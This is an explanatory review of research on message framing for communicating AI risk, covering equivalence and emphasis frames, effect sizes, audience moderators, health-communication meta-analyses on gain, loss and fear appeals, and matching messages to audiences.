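# Message framing and audience differences in communicating AI risk

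## What framing is and what it means for audiences to differ

Message framing means choosing what to say about an issue, and how to word it, so that some considerations stand out over others. Political scientists, psychologists, sociologists and communication researchers study it, usually by comparing how people react to different versions of a message. In AI risk communication, the messages warn about what artificial intelligence might do, and the audiences are people who could act on those warnings, such as voters, legislators and the staff of grant-making foundations. Researchers want to know which messages change what people think or do, and whether that depends on the audience.

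A hypothetical advocacy group wants to warn three audiences that a company might build an AI system it cannot control. A voter gets a leaflet from a local nurse: "AI companies are building machines they may not be able to switch off, and our hospital runs on the same networks. Ask your senator to make them prove it's safe first." A legislator gets a memo from a retired general: "Loss of control over an advanced AI system would be a national security emergency. Please co-sponsor the bill that lets the government order a shutdown." A foundation officer gets a letter from a computer science professor: "Humanity could permanently lose control of its future to AI systems. A grant of $400,000 would pay three researchers for a year to work on early detection."

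The danger is the same each time, but the group has changed the harm it names (to a hospital, to national security, to humanity's future), the wording, the speaker and the request all at once. If the officer writes a check and the voter throws the leaflet away, the group can't tell which change made the difference, or whether the officer was convinced before opening the envelope.

### The harm a message names

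Writers can choose from many AI harms to discuss. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters about 18 scenarios in seven classes: economic, ethical, misuse, accident, geopolitical, environmental and existential. Public debate tends to reduce these to two categories, existential risk and immediate harms. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Immediate harms are those already occurring or imminent, such as job loss, bias, misinformation and harm to children.

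The line between immediate and existential risks is blurry. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing systems can make other existential risks worse, so a present harm may also be a step toward a catastrophe. Survey respondents seem to distinguish the two more sharply. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran a factor analysis, a technique for finding which answers rise and fall together, and ratings of existential and immediate risks fell into separate clusters. That is reason enough for someone testing messages to treat them as separate messages, whatever the causal links between the risks.

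On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked it with pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The message presented the harm as extinction, compared it to two dangers already widely taken seriously, and came partly from the people building the technology. It didn't specify what should be done or who should do it.

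That may have been deliberate. The organizers wrote in a short preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, as saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks also named the immediate harms of malicious use and misinformation as problems to tackle at the same time.

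*Big bang, low bar* recounts how politicians in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament took up the subject that year. Meanwhile, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about doomsday when AI already posed risks. The extinction message reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the company, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

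### Equivalence frames and emphasis frames

An equivalence frame rewords a claim while keeping it logically the same. A speaker who puts the odds of human extinction over the decade at exactly 10% could also say that humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding it. The speaker could also change the unit, since 10% over ten years is about 1% a year if the danger is spread evenly. An emphasis frame stresses one true consideration over others. A speaker who talks about job loss and a speaker who talks about extinction can both be right, but they give their listeners different information.

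The most famous result on framing concerns equivalence. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between two programs and were told to treat the estimated outcomes as exact. One group of 152 read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

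| Version | Sure option | Gamble | Chose sure option | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% | 78% |

Saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as letting 400 die, and the two gambles are also identical. Every option has the same expected result, since a one-third chance of saving all 600 saves 200 on average. Yet the share choosing the sure option fell by 50 percentage points between the first framing and the second. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in other groups, including university faculty and physicians.

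They explained it with prospect theory, an account of choice in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel each additional unit less than the one before. A rough illustration helps. Suppose that the felt value of a number of lives is its square root. Saving 200 for certain is then worth about 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or about 8.2, so the sure option wins. In the other version, 400 certain deaths feel like −20, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths feels like about −16.3, so the gamble wins. (The square root is only for show. In the full theory, people also misjudge probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains.)

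The students in the experiment chose between a sure thing and a gamble, and the wording changed their willingness to take risks. They weren't asked how worried they were about the disease or whether the government should spend more on it, so the result doesn't show that AI warnings should talk about deaths. Few AI messages ask people to choose between a sure thing and a gamble, and they don't come with an exact scientific estimate that everyone accepts. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave 5% to outcomes such as extinction, and Hinton has said 10% to 20%.

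Most choices in AI risk communication are choices of emphasis. All four of the invented group's choices go beyond rewording a fixed fact. "Hospital" and "national security" are different claims about what would go wrong, a nurse and a general are different kinds of evidence that someone credible is worried, and a phone call is a smaller commitment for the recipient than a grant. A change in people's responses is therefore not necessarily a reasoning error, as it is in the disease problem, where people reverse their choice despite having the same facts. A voter who grows more worried after reading about extinction than after reading about job loss may have learned something.

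Emphasis frames are also more common in framing research as a whole. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, reports that about nine in ten frames in political communication experiments were emphasis frames and one in ten were equivalence frames. Some scholars want to reverse that balance because emphasis effects are hard to distinguish from agenda setting (making an issue seem important) and priming (bringing a consideration to mind so that people judge by it). Defenders of emphasis frames reply that politicians and journalists do choose what to stress, so experiments on emphasis come closer to real debate.

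The defenders have the stronger argument for someone who has to write a warning, because whether a leaflet works matters more than whether it works by framing or by priming. But the critics have a point about generality. Switching between lives saved and deaths can be used for almost any topic with numbers in it, whereas a finding about one job-loss message may not hold for the next one.

Brugman summarizes an argument by the psychologists Sher and McKenzie that even equivalence frames can convey different information, because listeners draw conclusions from which of two logically equivalent sentences a speaker chooses. For example, a listener can reasonably infer that someone who says "a 90% chance of survival" rather than "a 10% chance of extinction" probably wants to reassure.

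### Measuring what a message does

On September 30, 2026, three weeks after the Axios story, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In its 2023 press release, the Center for AI Safety had cited a poll in which 61% said that AI threatened humanity's future. These figures can't show whether three years of extinction warnings caused the 12-point difference, because the polls asked different questions and the people who answered had lived through three years of other AI news. Comparing people who have read a warning with people who haven't can't show whether warnings raise concern either, since worried people may be more likely to seek them out.

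Researchers avoid this problem with random assignment. They let chance decide who sees the message, so the two groups are alike on average in age, politics, prior worry and everything else, including traits nobody measured. Any later gap between the groups beyond what chance would produce is due to the message, and is called the persuasion effect. Hoes and Gilardi used random assignment in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. One group read five headlines about existential risk, another read five about immediate risks and a third read five about AI's benefits, while a control group read none. In the last experiment, with 4,800 Americans, the existential risk headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

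Whether an effect of 0.25 points is large depends partly on how widely answers vary, so researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread of answers around their average. An effect of 0.25 points is 0.25 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 1 point, but 0.2 if answers are more spread out and the standard deviation is 1.25 points. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations puts the average person who saw the message at about the 58th percentile of those who didn't, and the two groups' answers would still mostly overlap.

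For yes-or-no outcomes, such as support for a law, percentage points are easier to follow than standard deviations. A rise from 40% to 44% is 4 percentage points, though it can also be described as a 10% increase. If opinion is bell-shaped and about half of people support a law, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations raises support by about 4 points. The 50-point swing in the disease problem is far larger than anyone should expect from a leaflet about AI.

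### Two meanings of "audiences differ"

When people say that two audiences differ on AI risk, they may mean that one is more worried than the other (a difference in level) or that the same message changes one audience's views more (a difference in response). The two are easy to confuse because ordinary polls measure only level.

The tables below use invented numbers to show the percentage of teachers and engineers who call AI a serious threat, with and without a message. In the first table, one group is more likely than the other to call AI a serious threat, but the message has the same effect on both.

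| | No message | Message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 70% | 75% | +5 points |
| Engineers | 40% | 45% | +5 points |

In the second, they start level and respond differently.

| | No message | Message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 55% | 55% | 0 points |
| Engineers | 55% | 65% | +10 points |

In the first table, the existing message works as well on engineers as on teachers, so engineers may not need a message of their own. A campaigner who saw only the "no message" column might decide that they do. In the second table, the same column would suggest that occupation doesn't matter, and the campaigner would waste half the leaflets. If the two groups are equal in size, overall concern rises from 55% to 60% in both tables, so an experimenter who reported only the average effect couldn't tell the two tables apart.

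Researchers call a trait a moderator when it changes the size or direction of a message's effect. Occupation is a moderator in the second table but not in the first. Much of what is treated as knowledge about AI audiences concerns how worried each group already is. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 US adults, found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways, and that views did not closely follow age or party. These findings don't show whether a message about jobs would move the pessimists more than the optimists, or Democrats more than Republicans.

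Axios came closer to claiming that audiences respond differently to the same message. Its reporters wrote that AI researchers can use a 10% chance of doom as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while ordinary people hear the kind of risk they would never accept from an airplane. This is plausible, but it is the reporters' interpretation. Testing it would mean giving the same sentence to a random half of each group and comparing the effects between groups.

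Such comparisons are hard to interpret. One problem is the ceiling effect. If 95% of foundation officers are already worried, no message can raise that share by more than 5 points, so they will seem unresponsive next to voters who started at 50%. Another problem is that experimenters assign messages at random, but not occupations. If engineers respond more than teachers, the cause could be their training, age, income or any other difference between the two groups.

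Sample size is the hardest problem to overcome. If 2,000 people take part, half of them see the message and opinion is split about evenly, the standard error of the overall effect (its typical error from chance alone) is about 2.2 points. If the sample consists of 1,000 teachers and 1,000 engineers, the standard error is about 3.2 points for each group's effect and 4.5 points for the difference between them. That is twice the standard error of the overall effect, and halving a standard error takes four times as many people. Researchers therefore need four times the sample to detect a difference in response as to detect an overall effect of the same size. With 2,000 people, they would detect the 10-point gap in the second table about 60% of the time. They would usually miss a 5-point gap, and might then report that the audiences respond alike.

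## What health communication found about gain, loss and fear messages

A framing experiment needs thousands of participants, which few researchers can afford. But health communication researchers have run hundreds of small experiments, and others have pooled the results using meta-analysis, which averages them and gives larger studies more weight.

Health campaigns often have to choose between stating the benefits of acting (a gain frame) and stating the costs of not acting (a loss frame), and many of the experiments concern this choice. *Concrete Messages Increase Healthy Eating Preferences* (Balcetis, Manivannan and Cox, 2020) contrasts two American campaigns against smoking. The American Cancer Society used a gain frame, telling smokers that their circulation and lungs would improve if they quit. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a loss frame, featuring former smokers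 who had lost a jawbone or the ability to speak. The CDC advertisements were also fear appeals, because they described a threat to motivate people to protect themselves. People who warn about AI can likewise promise a safe future or describe a lost one, and can make the danger sound mild or terrifying.

### Prevention, detection and the risk of bad news

Whether a gain or loss frame works better may depend on what the message asks people to do. In *Shaping perceptions to motivate healthy behavior*, Rothman and Salovey (1997) noted that earlier findings were inconsistent and urged researchers to look at the context in which people make health decisions. They hypothesized that gain frames work better for encouraging people to prevent disease, as with sunscreen or exercise, and loss frames for encouraging them to detect it, as with a mammogram.

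They derived it from prospect theory, and *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) retraces the reasoning. In the disease problem, people avoided gambles when they thought about lives saved and accepted them when they thought about deaths. The argument treats detection as a gamble, because a woman who goes for a mammogram may learn that she has cancer, whereas someone who puts on sunscreen runs no such risk. Loss frames make people more willing to gamble, so they should persuade more women to get mammograms, while gain frames make people prefer the safe option and should therefore persuade more people to use sunscreen.

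Calling a mammogram a gamble is the weakest part of this argument. The test doesn't cause cancer, and a woman who skips it may still have an undetected tumor, so she could just as well see the appointment as the safe option. A leaflet can also describe the outcomes of having or skipping a mammogram without giving the exact odds that readers of the disease problem had. Even so, *Does perceived risk influence the effects of message framing?* (2016) describes the idea as central to research on health messages.

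### What the pooled trials found

A review of 94 studies, which Balcetis and colleagues summarize, gives some support to the prevention half of the hypothesis. It found gain frames more effective for behaviors such as exercising, quitting smoking and preventing skin cancer, but the correlation (*r*) between frame and outcome was only 0.083, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means the frame makes no difference. For two groups of equal size, a small *r* is about half the gap between them in standard deviations, so the gap here is about 0.17 standard deviations. If 50% of the people who read a loss message followed its advice, about 57% of those who read the gain message would.

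Even that advantage disappeared for messages about preventing skin cancer, one of the areas where the hypothesis should hold. O'Keefe and Wu (2012), in *Gain-Framed Messages Do Not Motivate Sun Protection*, pooled 33 comparisons of gain and loss messages, with 4,168 participants. The average *r* was −0.020, a tiny advantage for loss frames. The 95% confidence interval, the range of averages that fit the data reasonably well, ran from −0.060 to 0.019. It includes zero, so the data don't show that either frame is better. The review was large enough to have a 99% chance of detecting an average effect as small as 0.10.

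Relying on a single study from the same review would have misled a campaign, because individual studies found opposite effects. In 1999, Detweiler and colleagues compared a gain-framed brochure with a loss-framed one among 217 people and found the gain-framed brochure more effective (*r* = 0.122). In 2008, Ku's experiment with 467 people favored the loss-framed message (*r* = −0.155).

Two later reviews looked at attitudes and intentions separately. *Effects of Message Framing on Cancer Prevention and Detection Behaviors* (Ainiwaer, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) pooled 24 randomized trials. *The effects of gain-loss framed message on physical activity attitudes* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 1,355 adults who exercised less than the World Health Organization recommends. The table gives the difference between the two frames in standard deviations, and positive numbers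 mean the gain frame worked better.

| What the message asked for | Outcome | Average gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer prevention | Attitudes | 0.02 | −0.13 to 0.17 |
| Cancer prevention | Intentions | −0.05 | −0.19 to 0.09 |
| Cancer detection | Attitudes | −0.05 | −0.15 to 0.05 |
| Cancer detection | Intentions | 0.02 | −0.26 to 0.29 |
| Physical activity | Attitudes | −0.60 | −2.09 to 0.90 |
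| Physical activity | Intentions | 0.10 | −0.12 to 0.33 |
| Physical activity | Behavior | 0.15 | −0.04 to 0.34 |

Every interval includes zero. The physical activity trials don't rule out a modest gain advantage on behavior, and Jiang and colleagues did find one among young adults (0.38, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.63). But they rated the certainty of the evidence on behavior as low, and researchers who compare enough subgroups will find some differences by chance. *Choice architecture interventions to change physical activity and sedentary behavior* counted studies instead of averaging their results. After the messages stopped, gain frames did better on intentions in none of five studies and on activity in three of nine.

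The evidence for the hypothesis is strongest for screening. Six of the cancer trials, with 3,071 women, recorded whether participants went for breast or cervical screening, and more went after a loss message. The odds of going after a gain message were 76% of the odds after a loss message (odds ratio 0.76, interval 0.64 to 0.90). If half of the women who read the loss message went, about 43% of those who read the gain message would. Behavior is also the fairer test of the hypothesis, because *A triple test for behavioral economics models and public health policy* points out that prospect theory predicts what people do.

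Ainiwaer and colleagues conclude that the advantage of loss frames fades after six months, but their numbers don't show that. The odds ratio was 0.76 within six months and 0.73 later, so the later estimate of the advantage was slightly larger but less certain (its interval runs from 0.49 to 1.11). It is also odd that loss frames changed neither attitudes nor intentions in trials on the same two cancers. Perhaps the frame got women to the clinic without changing what they told researchers, or perhaps six trials came out the same way by chance.

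### A positive average and the next message

Studies of the same question give different answers partly by chance and partly because the message works better in some places, with some people or in some wordings. Researchers call the second kind of variation heterogeneity. A confidence interval doesn't show how much the effect varies from one use of the message to another, because it only gives a range for the average effect.

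Suppose a campaign sends a frightening leaflet to a random half of the residents in each of 100 large towns and a mild one to the other half. On average, the frightening leaflet raises support for a law by 5 points more than the mild one, but the effect varies between towns with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 towns, the average has a standard error of 1 point and a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 7 points, so the campaign can be sure that the frightening leaflet is better on average.

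In the 101st town, however, the effect could plausibly be anywhere from −15 to 25 points. This range is the 95% prediction interval, which should contain the effect in a new town 95% of the time. If effects follow a bell curve, the mild leaflet would do better in about 31% of towns. Testing the leaflets in another 300 towns would narrow the confidence interval, which would then run from 4 to 6 points, but the prediction interval would hardly change, because the effect would still vary from town to town.

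O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, calculated both intervals for 30 choices that writers face, using 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. The table below shows the choices closest to those in AI risk communication. A positive *r* means the option named was more persuasive than its alternative.

| Choice | Average *r* | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
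|---|---|---|---|
| Gain frame instead of loss frame | 0.016 | −0.003 to 0.035 | −0.149 to 0.180 |
| Stronger threat instead of weaker | 0.100 | 0.020 to 0.178 | −0.396 to 0.551 |
| Harm sounds more severe | 0.116 | 0.080 to 0.153 | −0.106 to 0.327 |
| Reader sounds more vulnerable | 0.159 | 0.085 to 0.231 | −0.245 to 0.516 |
| Response sounds more effective | 0.198 | 0.126 to 0.268 | −0.148 to 0.501 |
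| Response sounds easier to carry out | 0.199 | 0.124 to 0.272 | −0.138 to 0.495 |
| More evidence instead of less | 0.225 | 0.182 to 0.268 | 0.040 to 0.395 |

Stronger threats clearly do better than weaker ones on average, but the prediction interval is very wide. If the effects follow a bell curve, the weaker threat would do better about a third of the time. Loss frames would do better than gain frames about 42% of the time. Making the recommended response sound effective is more reliable, and would do worse than not doing so only about one time in eight. Of the 30 choices, 28 had prediction intervals that included zero. The exceptions were giving more evidence and a sales technique that briefly confuses listeners before making the pitch.

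These figures compare one message with another, so a small gap between two messages doesn't mean that neither works. Even when a weaker threat is more persuasive than a stronger one, both may persuade more people than no message would. Still, a clever frame probably won't double a campaign's effect.

O'Keefe and Hoeken found that message choices such as framing generally had no larger effects when they looked within particular kinds of messages and audiences. Across all 30 choices, the median average *r* was 0.10. It was 0.07 when they specified one condition and 0.06 when they specified two. The prediction intervals hardly narrowed, and 99% of those with two conditions included zero. Picking the most favorable pair of conditions for each choice raised the average by only about 0.07.

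They don't rule out subtler conditions that nobody has tested properly. Bartels and colleagues, for example, proposed that the better frame depends on how risky a person thinks the behavior is, rather than on whether it counts as prevention or detection. This would fix the weak step in Rothman and Salovey's argument, since women who fear a mammogram's result would respond to a different frame than women who find it reassuring. But O'Keefe and Hoeken found the evidence for this proposal mixed at best.

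The design of these experiments may be part of the problem. A study needs about 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an *r* of 0.10, but the median study in the 30 reviews had 161. Most studies also use only one message of each kind. O'Keefe and Hoeken compare this to picking one man and one woman to find out how men and women differ. A researcher could learn more by writing ten pairs of messages and checking whether the same frame is more persuasive in most of them.

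In their own experiment, Balcetis and colleagues varied other features of the message as well as the frame. They randomly gave online participants one of 16 messages about healthy eating, then asked them to choose one snack from pairs such as baby carrots and chips. In the 1,644 responses they analyzed, gain and loss frames led to similar choices. But people chose healthy snacks more often after reading that a good diet helps the heart pump blood than after reading that it improves cardiovascular health. This suggests that other features of a message may matter more than whether it describes gains or losses, although O'Keefe and Hoeken's warning about single experiments applies here too.

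### How people respond to a threat

Fear appeals have a more developed theory behind them than gain and loss frames do. The best-known model is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* explains that Witte built it by combining earlier theories and bringing fear back into them.

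In the model, people who receive a warning first appraise the threat by judging how bad the harm would be (its severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (their susceptibility). Tannenbaum and colleagues cite a Dutch study of breast cancer in which two versions of a message told women that one in 14 of them would develop the disease, but only one version added, "You also run that risk!" If the threat seems trivial or remote, people lose interest and the process ends.

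If a threat seems serious, people become afraid and consider whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). If they answer yes to both, they turn to danger control, which means dealing with the threat itself. Otherwise, they turn to fear control, which means trying to get rid of the fear without addressing the threat. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* mentions reactance, in which people resist a message that seems to pressure them, as one form of fear control.

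A smoker who sees a graphic warning about lung cancer might call a quit line if he believes that quitting would help and that he could manage it. If he has already failed five times, he might turn the page or remind himself of a grandfather who smoked until he was 90. A more graphic warning should then make him more likely to avoid or dismiss it, because it adds fear without making it easier to quit.

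The model therefore predicts that the effects of threat and efficacy depend on each other. A message with a strong threat and no credible response should do little good and may do harm. An older theory makes the simpler prediction that people start to avoid a message once it becomes too frightening, whatever response it recommends.

### What the fear trials found

Tannenbaum and colleagues tested these predictions on 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. They compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one, a neutral one or none, and averaged the effects on attitudes, intentions and behavior. Fear appeals moved people in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). If half of the comparison group did what the message recommended, about 61% of the group that saw the fear appeal would do so.

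Fear appeals that included an efficacy statement had an average effect of 0.43 (0.31 to 0.55), about twice the 0.21 (0.13 to 0.29) of those that didn't. But fear appeals without efficacy statements still worked on average, which contradicts the stronger claim that they backfire. Fear appeals also had larger effects when the recommended behavior was a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), than when it was a habit, such as regular exercise (0.21).

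In the 21 samples that compared them, high-fear messages worked about as well on average as moderate-fear ones, with a difference of −0.05 and an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. A writer who has already alarmed readers therefore probably gains little by alarming them more, though the interval is too wide to rule out a real effect in either direction. Rothman and Salovey's hypothesis was not supported here either. Fear appeals stress losses, so by that hypothesis they should work better for detection than for prevention. The average effect was 0.35 for detection and 0.27 for prevention, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

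The comparison groups make the overall figure of 0.29 hard to interpret. Where a study offered a choice of comparison groups, Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the fear appeal with no message, so part of the effect may come from information rather than fear. O'Keefe and Hoeken left the review out of their analysis for this reason. They instead used a comparison between strong and weak threats, which had an average *r* of 0.100, or about 0.20 standard deviations.

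Tannenbaum and colleagues report finding no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. Their conclusion applies to the average effect in each category they examined, and effects in individual samples varied far more. In a 1966 experiment with 52 smokers, the effect was −1.57 standard deviations, which is far too large to attribute to chance. A campaign can't assume that its own message will have the average effect of 248 others.

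Other researchers doubt that fear works on its own even on average. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behavior, and six qualified. Much as Witte's model predicts, threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high (by 0.31 standard deviations), and efficacy changed behavior only when threat was high (by 0.71).

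Tannenbaum and colleagues had far more data than Peters and colleagues, but they mostly compared messages with and without efficacy statements across different studies, which also differed in topic, audience and many other ways. Peters and colleagues chose experiments in which randomization could separate the effects of threat and efficacy, but they had only six, so one more study could change the conclusion.

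Some experiments in the larger review also varied efficacy, but they don't resolve the dispute. In Wong and Cappella's experiment, a threat changed intentions by 0.81 standard deviations with high efficacy and by −0.01 with low efficacy, among about 280 people in each comparison. In a much smaller experiment by Ordoñana and colleagues, the threat worked about equally well with an efficacy message (0.52) and without one (0.59). According to both reviews, a credible response makes a frightening message more effective, so a campaigner can add one without resolving the dispute.

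How often frightened people go on to act is less clear. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behavior, and it found that the same share of people got vaccinated whether or not the tetanus flipchart they saw included a fear appeal. Practitioners also disagree. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the CDC favors fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

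The evidence on audience differences is even thinner. Tannenbaum and colleagues found larger effects in samples with more women. O'Keefe and Wu found a hint of the reverse, with loss frames working better than gain frames only in samples with at most 60% women. They based this on the 12 of their 33 comparisons that reported the exact share of women, and warned that it might be a fluke. The two reviews asked different questions, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But neither compared men and women who had seen the same messages in the same study, so they give a campaign little basis for sending frightening leaflets to only one sex.

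### From personal protection to public policy

Messages about smoking or cancer ask people to protect themselves. Quitting, for example, protects a smoker's lungs whether or not anyone else quits. Messages about AI risk usually ask people to support a policy, and a voter who calls a senator about an AI bill protects nobody unless many others call, the senator listens, the bill passes and the law works.

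When voters are asked to call a legislator about an AI law, their self-efficacy is high because almost anyone can make a phone call, but their response efficacy is low because they have good reason to doubt that one call will matter. To show that an action works, a health leaflet can state that condoms prevent most infections. An AI leaflet would have to state that calls have changed votes before, or that the law would stop a dangerous system, and both claims are harder to prove. Witte's model suggests that such statements are worth adding when they are true, but the health trials can't show how much they would help.

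The *Statement on AI Risk* gave readers nothing to do, so as a fear appeal to the public it lacked the element with the strongest support in the health trials. But its organizers had a different aim.

Other health findings apply only loosely to AI risk. Signing a petition is a one-time act, like getting a vaccination, so a frightened reader may be more willing to sign one than to donate regularly. The distinction between prevention and detection doesn't fit policy. A law that requires companies to test AI systems for dangerous abilities looks like detection, but voters don't risk a bad diagnosis by supporting it, so there is no personal gamble for a loss frame to encourage.

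Health messages also describe a threat to the reader in particular, while AI messages often describe a threat to everyone. Tannenbaum and colleagues' data include a 1965 experiment in which Powell described the same kind of threat to listeners themselves, to their families or to the nation. The effects on attitudes were −0.52, 0.84 and 0.01 standard deviations, respectively. These results are too imprecise to show that AI warnings should talk about people's children, because each comparison involved fewer than 30 people and each figure could be off by about 0.8 in either direction.

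Environmental messages are a closer comparison for AI risk than smoking or sunscreen messages, because one household's recycling does little for that household. Balcetis and colleagues describe an experiment in Canada with the headlines "Recycle for a better Calgary Tomorrow" and "Recycle for a better Calgary Today". People who saw "Tomorrow" intended more strongly to recycle when they thought about what recycling would gain, and people who saw "Today" did so when they thought about what not recycling would lose. If this carried over to AI, messages about humanity's long-term future should describe what action would gain, and messages about this year's job losses should describe what inaction would lose. But the finding depends on a combination of two features, and such results rarely held up in O'Keefe and Hoeken's data. The comparison is also limited because recycling is something people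 do themselves.

Experiments on political framing are more relevant to AI risk communication than health experiments are. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) pooled 138 of them and found that framing can change political responses, but within limits.

One of those limits may be how much people already care about the issue. Many framing experiments use topics on which participants have few settled views and hear only the experimenter's side. In *Reality Bites*, Bechtel and colleagues (2015) ran a survey experiment in Switzerland during a heated referendum campaign on immigration. Voters responded to frames and party cues by moving further toward the position of the party they already supported, whichever side the message favored. A loss frame about immigration would thus have hardened opinion on both sides.

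Views on AI in the United States may not have divided by party yet. The CBS News survey found that they didn't closely follow party. Until they do, a new argument about AI can still reach people who don't yet know what their side thinks. If the parties take opposite positions on AI laws, the same messages will probably persuade fewer people on the opposing side and make some of them more opposed.

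## Matching a message to the traits of its recipients

If a message persuades one party's supporters and hardens the other's, a campaign could send each side something different. Psychologists call this matching, which means fitting a message to a trait of the people who receive it. Matching by group is targeting, as when a campaign sends every nurse in the state a leaflet about hospitals. Matching by individual is tailoring, as when it asks each nurse what worries her and writes to her about that. (Usage varies, and some researchers call both of them tailoring.)

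Matching relies on moderators, which are traits that change how people respond to a message. If nurses and accountants respond to every message alike, there is no point in printing a separate leaflet for nurses. But a moderator alone doesn't make matching worthwhile.

### When matching beats one good message

Suppose a campaign has two leaflets about AI, one on hospitals and one on bank fraud, and two audiences of equal size. The invented figures below show how many percentage points each leaflet adds to support for a law.

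| | Hospital leaflet | Fraud leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | +4 | +2 |
| Accountants | +2 | +3 |
| Average | +3 | +2.5 |

A campaign that can afford only one leaflet should print the one on hospitals, which gains 3 points on average. Sending each group the leaflet that works better for it gains 4 points among nurses and 3 among accountants, an average of 3.5, so matching adds half a point.

Now suppose the fraud leaflet moves accountants by only 1 point. Occupation is still a moderator, because the hospital leaflet moves nurses twice as far as accountants. But matching has no benefit here, because the hospital leaflet is now the better one for both groups. Matching helps only when the best message differs between groups.

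The campaign also has to know which recipients are nurses and which are accountants. In the table's figures, the wrong leaflet reduces the gain by 2 points for a nurse and 1 for an accountant. If the mailing list is wrong about a share *e* of each group, the average gain is 3.5 − 1.5*e*. Once a third of the list is wrong, the campaign would do just as well by sending everyone the hospital leaflet, and would save the cost of the list.

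### Which traits might matter, and why

People differ in whether they enjoy or avoid thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. The elaboration likelihood model explains why this trait might matter. *A theory-based and data-driven approach to promoting physical activity through message-based interventions* (Catellani, Biella and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the model, in which people process a message by one of two routes. On the central route, they think carefully about its content, and any change of mind tends to last. On the peripheral route, they save effort, so they may rely on cues such as the speaker's title.

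People with a high need for cognition should take the central route more often. A campaign might therefore send them a detailed argument for why an AI system could resist shutdown, and send everyone else a short endorsement from a well-known doctor. But people also think harder about messages that concern them, so someone who dislikes effortful thinking may still read every line of a leaflet about her own job.

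Another trait is motivational orientation, which regulatory focus theory divides into a promotion focus, on achieving gains and ideals, and a prevention focus, on avoiding losses and meeting obligations. A message should work better when its frame fits the reader's focus. This might explain why gain and loss frames did about equally well in the health trials, since opposite preferences would cancel out in the average. Catellani and colleagues sent 564 Italians a daily message about exercise for two weeks. They found links between people's focus, the emotions the messages aroused and how involved people felt. They didn't randomly assign anyone a focus or an emotion, so these links may not be causal.

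Experimenters can also induce a state of mind. In *Promoting the Avoidance of High-Calorie Snacks*, Pavey and Churchill (2014) had 152 students unscramble sentences containing words about freedom, words about pressure or neutral words. The students then read either a gain or a loss message about snacking and rated their intention to avoid snacks from 1 to 7.

| Words in the task | Gain message | Loss message |
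|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 4.26 | 3.33 |
| Neutral | 3.81 | 3.74 |
| Pressure | 3.50 | 3.88 |

The two messages did about equally well overall, but the gain message did clearly better after the words about freedom. However, each of the six averages comes from only about 25 students. In a second experiment with 242 people, the gain message again did better when the text stressed freedom, but only among participants with a body mass index above 25.

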